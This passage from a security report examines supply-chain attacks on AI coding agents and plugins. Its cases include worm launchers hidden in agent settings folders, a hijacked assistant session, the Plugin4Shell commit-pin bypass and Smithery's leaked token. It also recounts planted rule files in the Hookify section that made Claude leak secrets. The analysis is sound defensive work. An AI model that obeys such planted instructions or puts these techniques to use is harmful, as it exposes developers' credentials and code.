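SafeDep advises developers to delete an affected copy without opening it in any of these tools or running its tests, and to download the project again from a commit before the infection. An attacker who still has a working GitHub token can restore the launchers at any time, so the repository's owner also has to revoke that token and check the other branches.

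WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that in the keyv attack of August 2026, the infected packages ran the malware through an install script and the worm also committed five files to every branch it could reach. A team that cleaned only its main branch could bring the infection back by merging an old branch that still contained those files.

Miasma also became easier to copy on June 9, when an unknown person published what was supposedly its full toolkit, with code aimed at 15 coding agents. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google saw another malware family, Dustmaker, hide files in the settings folders of AI coding assistants. Google expects other groups to imitate the method.

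### About 100 repositories at one company

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, described a related case in September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026), an attacker took over an active AI coding assistant session belonging to a developer at an unnamed software company. The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation. The attacker then used the session to install a credential stealer from a malicious PyPI package.

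The attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to spread Shai-Hulud to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm took secrets and product source code from them. The attacker also poisoned a package that the company published. A second employee installed the poisoned version, causing another infection.

Mandiant has not said publicly when this happened or how the attacker took over the session, and nothing links it to Miasma or the keyv attack. It is also unclear whether this worm used start-up hooks. The case shows how far one developer's access can extend inside a company, where a single token may open many private repositories.

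Mandiant recommends checking packages that an AI suggests against approved lists and cryptographic checksums, and sending all downloads through an internal registry. These measures could have stopped the first package if nobody had approved it. They would have done less to protect the second employee, who installed a package under the company's own name. Mandiant also advises keeping long-lived tokens out of reach of extensions, which would have limited what the attacker could do after either infection.

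### What a lock file leaves out

A dependency list, or a lock file with hashes, describes packages. It can show that a project uses mcp-remote 0.1.15, but not that mcp-remote will start PowerShell. It also omits the hook in `.claude/settings.json`, the command in an MCP configuration and the copy of Bun that Miasma downloaded from GitHub. A project could pass a lock file check and still start the worm when a developer opened its folder.

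A commit labeled as a dependency update deserves a closer look if it also adds a program and several settings files. SafeDep recommends treating unexpected changes in `.claude`, `.gemini`, `.cursor` and `.vscode` as possible attacks. Developers often skip these folders in reviews because they usually contain only personal preferences.

Watching those four folders is not enough, though. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let Git's own settings run commands in seven coding agents. Four of the flaws had no patch at the time. A normal clone does not copy Git's local configuration file, but the file does arrive when the whole folder is shared in another way, such as in an archive. A review of the project's tracked files would not include it.

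### Allow lists, sandboxes and process monitoring

An allow list of complete commands works well for a hosted service such as Flowise, whose operator can choose the few servers customers may start. Obsidian recommends turning STDIO off by default or isolating its processes. On a programmer's laptop, the list would have to cover hooks and editor tasks as well as MCP servers. It would also have to specify the contents of each approved script, because an attacker who can change the repository can replace the script without changing the command.

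A sandbox limits what a program can do once it is running. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends containers, as Stacklok does, that have no access to the user's home folder and block outgoing connections by default. Some plugins are hard to confine this way. For example, mcp-remote has to open a browser on the user's computer.

A container around each MCP server would not have stopped Miasma, because the client or editor runs the hook outside the server's container. The sandbox would have to contain the whole coding tool, which usually needs the project's files and often a GitHub token. Network rules have a similar gap, because Miasma downloaded Bun from GitHub and sent the stolen credentials there, and most developers can't block GitHub. A token that can write only to the current project would limit the spread, even if the worm stole it.

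Installer sandboxes protect only the installation step. SafeDep, which develops one called PMG, studied the published Miasma code in *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* to find out which techniques PMG should withstand. Such a sandbox can contain the malicious `binding.gyp` file because npm processes it during installation, but it has no effect when VS Code starts a task from a folder the user has just opened.

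Process monitoring records which program started which, so it can connect the steps that a lock file leaves out. A security team could see Claude Code start Node.js with a file from `.github`, and then see Node.js download and start Bun. For mcp-remote, the warning sign would be PowerShell running an unexpected command during a login. But coding agents routinely start shells and download tools, so a rule that reports every such process would produce far too many alerts.

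The worm's speed is also a problem. In the mantine-datatable attack, it made its first push about 25 seconds after creating a repository for the stolen data. An alert that a person has to read would help with the clean-up but would not stop the theft. But GitHub can require a second person to approve changes to a project's main branch, which would have blocked the worm's direct push to mantine-datatable unless the stolen token had permission to override the rule.

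## Environment variables: Smithery's leaked secrets and a redirected API address

Miasma needed GitHub tokens to spread, and many developers keep them in environment variables. Environment variables also hold settings, so someone who can set the right one can change what a program does without editing its code or dependencies.

### What a subprocess inherits

A subprocess inherits its parent's environment variables unless the parent supplies a different list. If a developer's shell profile exports an API key, the key passes by default from the shell to the client, then to `npx`, the MCP server and anything the server starts.

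Once the server has the key, any package loaded into it can read all of the server's environment variables with one ordinary expression. This triggers no permission prompt and opens no file, so the theft is hard to notice.

### What SDKs and clients pass on

By default, the official MCP SDKs let a local server inherit only a short list of environment variables. The Python SDK copies these and adds any from the server's configuration, according to the source code in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* reference page. Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio* describes the TypeScript SDK's list as variables "deemed safe to inherit". On macOS and Linux, that list is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`, according to a copy of the source file in Glama's *Codebase MCP*. None of these variables normally contains a secret.

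The C# SDK passes all environment variables to the server by default. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* warns that these include credentials such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `GITHUB_TOKEN` unless the developer turns inheritance off. It adds that a developer might hesitate to do so because some servers fail to start without variables that are missing from the short list, such as the location of Java or the address of a company's proxy.

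A client can override its SDK's default. Claude Code uses the TypeScript SDK, but its local MCP servers inherit the user's shell environment unless the user sets an option, as Anthropic's *Environment variables* shows.

| Software | What a subprocess gets by default | How to pass on less |
|---|---|---|
| Python and TypeScript SDKs | The short list | Already restricted |
| C# SDK | Everything | Turn off `InheritEnvironmentVariables` and supply the short list |
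| Claude Code, local MCP servers | The shell environment | `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV` |
| Claude Code, hooks and shell commands | The shell environment | `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` |
| Codex, shell commands | The full environment, before any filters | `shell_environment_policy` |

Codex limits access to environment variables more strictly for MCP servers than for shell commands. The description of a code change, *feat: update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env*, explains that developers often have API keys in their environment and that a server should get one only if the user has configured it. The description credits Claude Code with the idea, although Claude Code's documentation now describes the restricted environment as optional.

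According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), Codex can start from all environment variables, a minimal set or none when it sets up a shell command. It can then remove variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to keep this filter on explicitly, which is safer than relying on the default. A filter that checks only names will miss `DATABASE_URL`, even though database addresses often contain a password, and may remove a harmless variable that a tool needs.

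Claude Code's `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` checks the values of environment variables as well as their names, and it covers hooks, shell commands and local MCP servers. According to Anthropic, it deliberately leaves GitHub tokens in place, presumably because so many development commands need them. A worm like Miasma could therefore still find the credential it most needs. The allowlist option for MCP servers is stricter because it passes only the variables on the baseline list or in the server's own configuration.

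### One weather key, two environments

Suppose a developer installs a server that looks up weather forecasts. It needs one key, `WEATHER_API_KEY`. An attacker has hijacked a transitive dependency several steps below it, and the malicious code runs when the server starts. This is what the code could read from the environment in each case:

| Variable | What a thief could do with it | Full shell environment | Short list plus the weather key |
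|---|---|---|---|
| `WEATHER_API_KEY` | Request forecasts at the developer's expense | Yes | Yes |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Change the developer's repositories | Yes | No |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Use the company's cloud account, with its matching key ID | Yes | No |
| `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | Run models and read shared files | Yes | No |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Log in to a database | Yes | No |

The short list reduces the loss from five secrets to one. It also protects the installation step, because `npx` starts with the same short list and can't pass the other secrets to an install script. The weather key is still exposed, because the server needs it to work.

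However, the malicious code still runs with the developer's permissions. It can open the AWS credentials file in the home folder or the shell profile where the developer exported the keys. On Linux, it can usually also read the variables the client started with. A short list is therefore most useful when combined with a container that has no access to the user's files or other processes.

Clients also write secrets to disk themselves. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that Codex saves shell snapshots containing API keys in plain text, and that its environment policy does not apply to these snapshots. Claude Code records the contents of files it reads, including `.env` files, in its session transcripts. Vaughan also cites research by the security company Netwrix, which found that Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Cline and Continue.dev all stored login tokens and API keys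 in plain text. Claude Code users can turn transcripts off, but then they can't resume old sessions.

### Smithery: one token for 3,243 apps

Moving a server to a remote host, as FutureSearch did after the LiteLLM attack, keeps the server's packages away from all these files. Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, hosts servers written by other people. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a security company that looks for leaked credentials, found a flaw that gave it control of the servers Smithery hosted.

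To host a server on Smithery, a developer put its code, build instructions and a configuration file in a GitHub repository. Smithery then built the code into a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. The configuration file named the folder that Docker could read during the build. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the developer's repository.

GitGuardian submitted a server whose configuration pointed one level above the repository, which turned out to be the home folder of the account that ran the builds. GitGuardian's build instructions sent out a list of the files in that folder, then the contents of the file that held Docker's saved login.

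The login contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the servers. Smithery needed a token to store finished images, but Fly.io uses the same kind of token to control machines, and this one allowed both. It gave access to 3,243 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers and some of them part of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian could run commands on them with full administrator rights.

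GitGuardian recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found an API key for Brave Search in a client's request. It estimated that an attacker could have done the same on the other servers and collected keys from thousands of customers, but it demonstrated the capture on only one server and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw. Smithery replaced the token the day after GitGuardian reported the problem and finished its fix a day later.

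As at LiteLLM, the build machine had a credential that could do far more than the build required. Leaking a token limited to storing images would still have been serious, because an attacker might have replaced an image, but the attacker could not have used it to run commands on every server at once.

### Is a remote host safer?

The Smithery flaw would not have exposed a user's SSH keys or source code, because the compromised servers ran elsewhere. The advice to move plugins off the laptop is therefore sound for those files. But filtering the laptop's environment would not have protected the Brave key, which the client had to send to Smithery for the server to work. Running each server on its own virtual machine didn't protect the key either, because the stolen token controlled all the machines.

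The risk of using a hosted server depends heavily on who runs it. GitGuardian gives the example of Sentry, an error-monitoring service that hosts its own MCP server. Customers already trust Sentry with their data there, so using the server doesn't involve another company. When Smithery hosts a server for Brave Search, a second company handles the user's Brave key, and a break-in at Smithery can expose the keys for many unrelated services. A remote server run by the service it connects to therefore seems clearly better than a local one with dozens of unpinned packages. With a third-party host, the choice depends more on how sensitive the key is. Losing a weather key does little harm and the key is easy to replace, while a database password may justify running the server in a self-hosted container.

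### A project that changed where Claude Code sent its key

In the Smithery case, the danger was code that could read secrets, whereas in CVE-2026-21852 an environment variable changed how a trusted program behaved.

Claude Code reads settings from `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder. Teams use this file to share a configuration, which can include environment variables. These normally override variables of the same name in the user's shell. The variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and companies use it to route requests through their own gateway.

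*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how the two researchers, working at the security company Check Point, found the flaw. They had set Claude Code's API address to a proxy on their own machine so they could watch its traffic. Several requests arrived before they had answered the prompt that asks whether the user trusts the folder. Each contained their full Anthropic API key, and some also seemed to include file names and recent commit messages.

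An attacker could therefore publish a repository whose settings file contained the attacker's address. If someone downloaded the repository and started a vulnerable version of the genuine Claude Code program in it, the program would have sent their key to the attacker, even if they then declined to trust the folder. The attack needed no malicious package or extra subprocess, so pins, lock files and package audits would not have detected it.

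An attacker with the key could access a team's files as well as spend its money. Anthropic's API lets a team keep shared files in a workspace, and any key for that workspace gives access to them. Users' uploads can't be downloaded directly, but files created by Claude's code execution tool can, so Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to use the tool to make a copy. They could also delete files and upload new ones.

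Check Point reported the flaw on October 28, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it sends any API requests. Anthropic's *Malicious repo configuration can trigger data leakage via environment configuration* (2026) rates the flaw as moderate and lists version 2.0.65 as the first safe one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), the public vulnerability record, includes a January assessment that found no known exploitation.

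Donenfeld and Vanunu had already found a similar ordering flaw. A project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, and Claude Code then started them while the trust prompt was still on the screen. Anthropic fixed it in September 2025.

### What trusting a folder still allows

With the fix, Claude Code prompts the user first, but the user still has to judge whether to trust the project. Anthropic's current documentation marks some variables as ignored in project settings, including the one for Claude Code's login token and several that control where it sends usage data, but the entry for `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` has no such note. Someone who trusts a folder therefore probably also accepts any API address set in its project settings, even one added by a later commit.

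A malicious package that can write to the laptop's home folder could add the same variable to the user's own settings file without touching the project's settings. The user's file applies to every project, and a running session picks up most changes as soon as the file is saved. Removing the package would leave the false address in place, much as `npm uninstall` leaves Miasma's launchers behind.

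### Variables that choose or load code

`ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` is specific to one company's software, but the package runners and languages behind most plugins have variables with similar power:

| Variable | Program that reads it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `npm_config_registry` | npm and npx | Changes the registry that packages come from |
| `PIP_INDEX_URL` | pip | Does the same for Python packages |
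| `UV_DEFAULT_INDEX` | uv and uvx | Does the same for uv |
| `PIP_EXTRA_INDEX_URL` | pip | Adds another source, from which pip may take a higher version |
| `PYTHONPATH` | Python | Adds folders that Python searches before its installed packages |
| `NODE_OPTIONS` | Node.js | Can load an extra file before the program starts |
| `LD_PRELOAD` | Linux | Loads an extra library into programs |
| `PATH` | The operating system | Decides which program runs under a name such as `npx` |

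All of these have legitimate uses. For example, a company may run a private registry, and a developer may use `PYTHONPATH` to test a library before publishing it.

The registry variables undermine a version pin because a pin such as `date-reader==2.2.0` doesn't specify the registry. An attacker's registry can serve a different program under the same name and version number. A cooldown doesn't help much, because the installer gets the publication date from the registry, where the attacker can backdate it. `npm audit` also queries the configured registry, so the attacker may return a clean result. A lock file with hashes does protect against this substitution, provided the installer uses it.

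Even checking hashes doesn't protect against environment variables that load code. An installer can fetch the right files and verify every hash, but if `PYTHONPATH` points to an attacker's folder, Python can still load a different module of the same name from there. `NODE_OPTIONS` and `LD_PRELOAD` can add code that isn't in any dependency list. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference*, the documentation for a small security tool, points out that `LD_PRELOAD` can hijack a trusted program this way. The attacker first has to get a file onto the machine, but a downloaded repository can contain one.

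Environment variables can also switch off defences. npm gives them priority over the user's `.npmrc` file, so setting `npm_config_ignore_scripts` to false turns install scripts back on for a user who had disabled them in that file.

An attacker could set these variables in the shell profile, in a server's configuration entry, which usually has a section for them, or possibly in Claude Code's project settings. Claude Code writes the variables from the settings file into its own environment, with some exceptions, and its subprocesses can inherit them. Reviewers should therefore treat a new line in an environment variable section as they would a new dependency. A line that changes a registry address affects every package the installer fetches from then on.

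Removing credentials from the environment doesn't solve this problem, because `NODE_OPTIONS` and `PYTHONPATH` don't look like secrets. Assay has a separate option to remove variables that influence which code runs. The SDKs' short list includes only `PATH` from the table, although a server's configuration can add the others back.

The short list can also remove a protection by accident. Suppose a company sets `npm_config_registry` so that all downloads go through an internal registry that blocks unapproved packages. If the client drops the variable, `npx` will go back to the public npm registry without warning. The same can happen to a cooldown that the user set through an environment variable. Both settings are safer in the installer's configuration file, which it can still find because `HOME` is on the short list.

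### How MCP servers store credentials

Developers often publish secrets by mistake. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Secrets Sprawl at Scale* (2026) summarises GitGuardian's annual count of 29 million new credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The affected products include MCP servers and services that people often connect to them, such as Brave Search and Supabase. The total covers all kinds of software, so it is better evidence of a general habit than of how MCP servers store their keys.

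GitGuardian's Smithery research found that most servers (it gives no percentage) connect to outside services with static, long-lived credentials such as ordinary API keys, against the advice in MCP's documentation. A static key works for whoever has it until someone cancels it, and many services offer only keys with broad access.

Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* distinguishes between credentials stored on the server and those in the client's configuration. A server key shared by all users may give each of them more access than they need. A client key can belong to one person, but it often ends up as plain text in a configuration file, which can be committed to GitHub if it is part of a project.

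### Short-lived tokens and secret brokers

Trend Micro considers it safest, at least in theory, for the client to get an OAuth token when it needs one and keep it in a vault, a protected store for secrets. The configuration file then contains a reference to the token instead of a secret. With OAuth, the user signs in to the service, which issues a token that can be limited to certain actions and usually expires.

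MCP's C# SDK supports a version of this for companies. An employee signs in once with the company's identity provider and doesn't have to paste a key into a file. The client exchanges proof of that sign-in for a temporary grant, then exchanges the grant for an access token to one MCP server. The SDK reuses the token until it expires.

If Smithery's clients had sent tokens like these, an attacker who recorded the traffic might have had minutes or hours to use each one, whereas a static key could have worked for years. Expiry doesn't help while the attacker controls the server, because the next token will arrive there too. OAuth systems often also keep a longer-lived secret for obtaining new tokens. GitGuardian cites the 2025 attack on the sales software company Salesloft, in which attackers exploited the OAuth secrets the company stored for its customers. A narrow scope, such as permission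 only to read one calendar, is therefore at least as important as a short lifetime, because it limits the harm an attacker can do with a stolen token.

A secret broker keeps the key away from the plugin altogether. This separate program receives the plugin's requests, adds the key and forwards them to the service. In the weather example, the malicious dependency could still request forecasts while the server was running, but it could not copy the key and use it elsewhere. The broker could also limit the number of requests and block those to any address other than the service's.

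This works only if the plugin can't read the broker's files or memory, so the broker needs its own container, user account or machine. A broker that holds many users' keys also becomes a valuable target, as Smithery was. Because a broker has to forward requests that look legitimate, it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, for instance, unless it also checked each email's recipients.

A broker is probably not worth the trouble for a single developer with a weather key, for whom a short list of environment variables and a low-value, restricted key are enough. A company with hundreds of developers has more reason to run one, and can do so even for Claude Code by pointing `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` at a gateway that holds the real Anthropic key. A malicious project that changed the address would then collect only the developer's gateway credential, which the company could make useless outside its own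 network.

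## Plugin4Shell: commit pins that were never checked

A secret broker limits what a malicious plugin can steal once it is installed, while a commit pin is meant to keep the malicious version off the machine.

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies every saved state of a project by a commit hash, a string normally 40 characters long. It computes the hash from the project's files, the author, the date, the commit message and the hash of the previous commit, so changing one character in any file produces a different hash. A marketplace can therefore review a plugin at one commit and record that commit's hash in the plugin's entry. Every client should then install exactly the files the reviewers saw, even if the repository changes later.

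On September 17, 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from git but never checked which commit they got.

### How an approved repository can change

Skill directories often don't store the skills they list. Orca Security explains that the directory's website shows install counts, audit results and a description, while the skill itself usually comes from GitHub when the user installs it. The audit covers the files as they were on the day it was done, not later changes. The Paperclip clones went from harmless to malicious through such changes in six days.

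Attackers can also add malware to genuine projects. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker had been publishing fake copies of popular skills since July. On November 26, 487 public repositories still contained the malware. Twenty of these were real developers' repositories that the attacker had changed with a stolen GitHub token. Anyone who had pinned one of those 20 to an earlier commit would have kept the clean files, but pinning doesn't protect someone who picks a fake copy that is already malicious.

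An attacker may not need a token. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) explains how an attacker can take over a repository's address after its owner renames their GitHub account. The old username becomes available, so the attacker can register it and create a repository with the same name. Any directory that still links to the old address then sends users to the attacker's repository. Researchers who studied this problem found seven abandoned repositories at risk, which supplied 121 skills, one of them with more than 1,000 recorded installs. They showed that a takeover was possible but did not show that criminals had carried one out.

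A working commit pin protects against this, because the attacker can't give new code the old hash. If the new repository lacks the pinned commit, the installation fails. If the attacker copies the original history into it, the client gets the original files.

AIR Security gives a much larger figure of 925 skills, which it says "were hijacked out from under their maintainers", affecting 134,000 agents. It does not list the skills or explain its counting method. The 925 are probably skills that the company could take over, or did take over as a demonstration, although the quoted wording literally means that all of them were taken over. The company presents the number as a result of its own research, and in the same passage it says it "seized control" of over 26,000 agents with an experimental skill. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, describes that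 skill as harmless and says only that it reportedly reached those agents. The 134,000 is even harder to interpret, and may come from install counts, like the figure for the Paperclip clones.

### A branch with the name of a commit

Git users can refer to a commit by its hash or through a branch, a named line of work that moves forward as developers add commits. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that git allows almost any branch name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a name could mean either, git's checkout command uses the branch.

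In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack worked like this:

1. A marketplace reviews a harmless version of a plugin and records its commit hash.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with that hash as its name, puts different code on it and makes it the default branch.
3. The client downloads the repository. Git sets up a local branch only for the default one, so the client now has a local branch named after the hash.
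4. The client asks git to check out the hash. Git finds the branch of that name and checks out the attacker's code.
5. The client installs this code and reports a successful installation at the pinned commit.

The missing comparison belongs between the last two steps. The client has to get the hash of the commit it has just checked out from git, compare it with the marketplace's hash, and stop if they differ. Constantin says the fix takes one line.

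This comparison is still necessary because Git's integrity checks only establish that a set of files belongs to a particular commit. The attacker's files pass those checks because they do belong to the attacker's commit, and Git could not detect that the client wanted a different one.

Gemini CLI made the same mistake with the name `FETCH_HEAD`, git's label for whatever it fetched last. It fetched the correct commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, git checked out the branch instead. The same comparison would catch this, because it depends only on which commit ends up checked out.

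### Why nobody had to click

AIR Security calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that the attack requires automatic updates to be on. The client then fetches the attacker's files by itself, even though the pin looks the same as it did when it was reviewed, and any session-start hook in those files runs when the next session begins.

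Claude Code leaves automatic updates off by default for third-party marketplaces, so an attacker using one would normally have had to wait for someone to install or update the plugin. The claim that the attack needs no interaction is therefore true only for some users.

The flaw mattered most to organisations that had reviewed a plugin commit and pinned it to avoid running whatever the repository's owner put on the default branch. A vulnerable client could expose them to that risk again without warning, while companies that follow the default branch had already accepted it.

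### What a marketplace could do about it

A marketplace can record the right hash, but the client interprets it on the user's computer. As a partial defence, AIR Security suggests that marketplaces accept plugins only from hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes. In practice this means GitHub, so a marketplace would have to exclude other hosts that the clients officially support. This defence also doesn't protect Gemini CLI, because the name `FETCH_HEAD` doesn't look like a hash.

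This detail also makes the flaw narrower than the company's headline of "millions of agents affected" suggests. If GitHub rejects such branch names, an attacker could not have used the trick against Claude Code, Codex or Copilot through a plugin hosted there, even by taking over an old GitHub username. The exposure depended on how many people used pinned plugins from other hosts, which was probably far fewer than the total number of users.

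A marketplace could also keep its own copy of each reviewed plugin and have clients install from that copy. The plugin's author could not add a branch to a repository the marketplace controls. The marketplace would have the extra work of copying every update, but this option weakens the claim that no marketplace can fix the flaw. AIR Security itself says that customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected.

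The company has a commercial interest in the subject. It launched publicly two weeks before the disclosure with a product that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. The company's broader claims deserve more caution, including its description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. GitGuardian had found the Smithery flaw, which was also in a service that distributes plugins, more than a year earlier.

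### Two clients with a fix and two without

Constantin gave the following status on September 21:

| Client | Branch name that misled git | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The pinned hash | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | The pinned hash | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | The pinned hash | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | `FETCH_HEAD` | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the product |

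It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed Copilot since then. Until it names a fixed version, it is safest to assume that Copilot is still vulnerable. Sakis writes that users of the two unpatched clients can only limit the ways they can be attacked. For Copilot, this could mean turning off automatic plugin updates where possible and installing only plugins hosted on GitHub. Restricting plugins to GitHub wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, so its users are better off switching to another client or avoiding third-party plugins.

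Users of Claude Code and Codex need to update the client itself, because updating a plugin doesn't add the missing check. Anyone who used an older client to install a pinned plugin from a host other than GitHub also has reason to compare the installed files with the reviewed commit.

### Whether Claude Code has commit pins at all

Anthropic's documentation describes commit pins, and a commit hash works as a content hash if the client checks it. Claude Code therefore had pins to bypass, contrary to Red Hat's claim that "the marketplace offers no content-hash pinning".

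The marketplace's owner decides whether to use the pin, though. Red Hat's guide, published a month before the disclosure, said that updates "carry no verification". Even a pin added no verification before version 2.1.179, because Claude Code accepted the hash without comparing it with anything.

Red Hat recommends that plugin authors point users to a tagged release and protect their tags. But after the Trivy attack, a commit hash looks like the better choice for a marketplace, now that Claude Code checks it.

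### A pinned plugin that runs an unpinned package

Even a correctly checked pin covers only the files in the plugin's repository. Suppose a marketplace has reviewed the invented notes plugin and pinned it to one commit. At that commit, the plugin's MCP configuration contains this entry:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "notes-server"]
    }
  }
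}
```

With the `-y` option, `npx` installs the package without a confirmation prompt. On Monday, when the reviewers test the plugin, `npx` downloads notes-server 1.4.0, which is harmless. On Thursday, an attacker steals the maintainer's npm token and publishes version 1.4.1, which contains malware.

On Friday a new user installs the plugin with a fixed version of Claude Code. The client compares the commit hashes. They match, so it installs exactly the files the marketplace approved and then runs the command in the configuration. Because there is no copy of notes-server on the computer, `npx` downloads version 1.4.1. The commit check worked correctly, because the line that names notes-server has not changed since Monday.

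Writing `notes-server@1.4.0` would block the new release but, as in the LiteLLM case, still let that package's own dependencies change. For a more complete solution, the author can put the server's code and a lock file in the plugin's repository. The plugin can then install the packages with `npm ci`, which follows the lock file exactly, and start the installed copy instead of calling `npx`. The commit then fixes the lock file, whose hashes fix the contents of the packages.

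This slows updates, because when any of those packages needs a security fix, the author has to update the lock file and the marketplace has to review and pin a new commit. Reviewers also have to look at the packages themselves.

Skills have the same gap. Eriksen found the instruction to run `npx react-codeshift` in hundreds of repositories, and its text would have been the same before and after someone registered the package.

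*skills registry threat models* (2026) describes a less visible version of the problem. Some skill installers silently try npm or PyPI when a name is missing from the skill index. Some may do this even when the index lists the name but lacks the requested version. An attacker could then publish a higher version under that name on the package registry and capture later installs without changing the real skill's repository.

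### Instructions that arrive after the review

The experimental skill that AIR Security released in June exploited another gap by telling agents to read further instructions from a web page. After the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, AIR Security rewrote the page. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traces the skill's pull request and review on GitHub and explains that the scanners could not have caught the attack because they examined the skill at review time, while the agent read the page at run time.

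A commit pin would not have stopped AIR Security's first experiment, because the skill's own text stayed the same. The company presents pinning as the industry's answer to "exactly this kind of rug-pull", which is fair for a repository that changes hands but not for that experiment. A reviewer can reduce the risk by rejecting skills that take instructions from outside pages, although many harmless skills have good reasons to link to online documentation.

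A plugin can also read new instructions from the user's own project. Red Hat describes a flaw that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. An attacker could therefore influence Claude by putting a file in a repository that a Hookify user then opened. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, five malicious files disguised as ordinary project conventions all made the model leak environment variables and local secrets.

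Anthropic closed the report because Hookify was working as designed. In its view, a user who trusts a folder also trusts the instructions inside it. A commit pin on Hookify would not have helped, because the attacker changed only the project, not the plugin.

Remote MCP servers are outside the pin as well, because the commit fixes only the server's address.

### Hashing what is on the disk

A client checks a commit pin when it installs or updates a plugin, but malware can change the files later. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill that uninstalled Claude's built-in skill-creator and put a copycat in its place without telling the user.

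Users can check for such changes themselves. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small script that the software team Workloft wrote to hash each of the 60 skills, plugins and other add-ons on its main agent machine. The script covers every file in them and the Python packages of a local MCP server, which a commit pin would miss. Each day it compares the files with the recorded hashes and lists anything new, changed or missing. It won't accept a changed add-on as the new reference for 14 days unless someone gives a written reason.

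The script handled all ten cases in the team's test, including a single line added to a skill's instructions and an edited file with a faked date. The team tried its existing scan on six of these changes, and it missed all six. The script's result is unsurprising, since a hash comparison detects practically any change to a file it covers, but it does show that the script covers the right folders. The script would probably also have detected files swapped through Plugin4Shell, even though the client reported the correct commit.

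The script uses whatever is on the machine at the first hash as its baseline, including any malware, and it can't detect changes on a remote server. Packages that `npx` keeps in its cache need to be added to the list of folders. The check also finds changes only after they have happened. Workloft runs it at 4 a.m., so a malicious session-start hook that arrived at 9 a.m. could be active for 19 hours before anyone received an alert.

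## A census of 21,643 MCP servers: what auditing finds and misses

A daily hash check like Workloft's shows that a plugin has changed, but not whether its code was safe to begin with. Finding that out requires examining the code, and the official MCP registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, far too many to review by hand. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every entry, ran an automated scanner on as many of the servers as possible, and checked how often the scanner was right.

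### What the census covered

The registry holds 72,606 records, one for each version of a server. A record can contain a description, the names of packages and the address of a remote server, but it never lists the server's tools. Kraishan got the servers' code from GitHub. About four-fifths of the servers named a repository there, but for 2,548 of these the repository no longer existed. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, two-thirds of the registry. The scanner read at most 40 files from each repository, so it could have missed problems in large projects.

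The scanner searched for 31 text patterns in eight classes, without running the servers or tracing data through their code. It scanned the servers' own repositories, not the packages that users download from npm or PyPI. The malicious releases of LiteLLM and axios existed only on those registries, so this kind of scan would have missed them. The census therefore measures carelessness in MCP servers and provides little evidence about hijacked packages.

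| Class | Servers flagged | Share of warnings that were correct | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without a login | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked requests to other addresses | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
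| Passing on a caller's token | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | – | – |

### 152 warnings, about 25 real flaws

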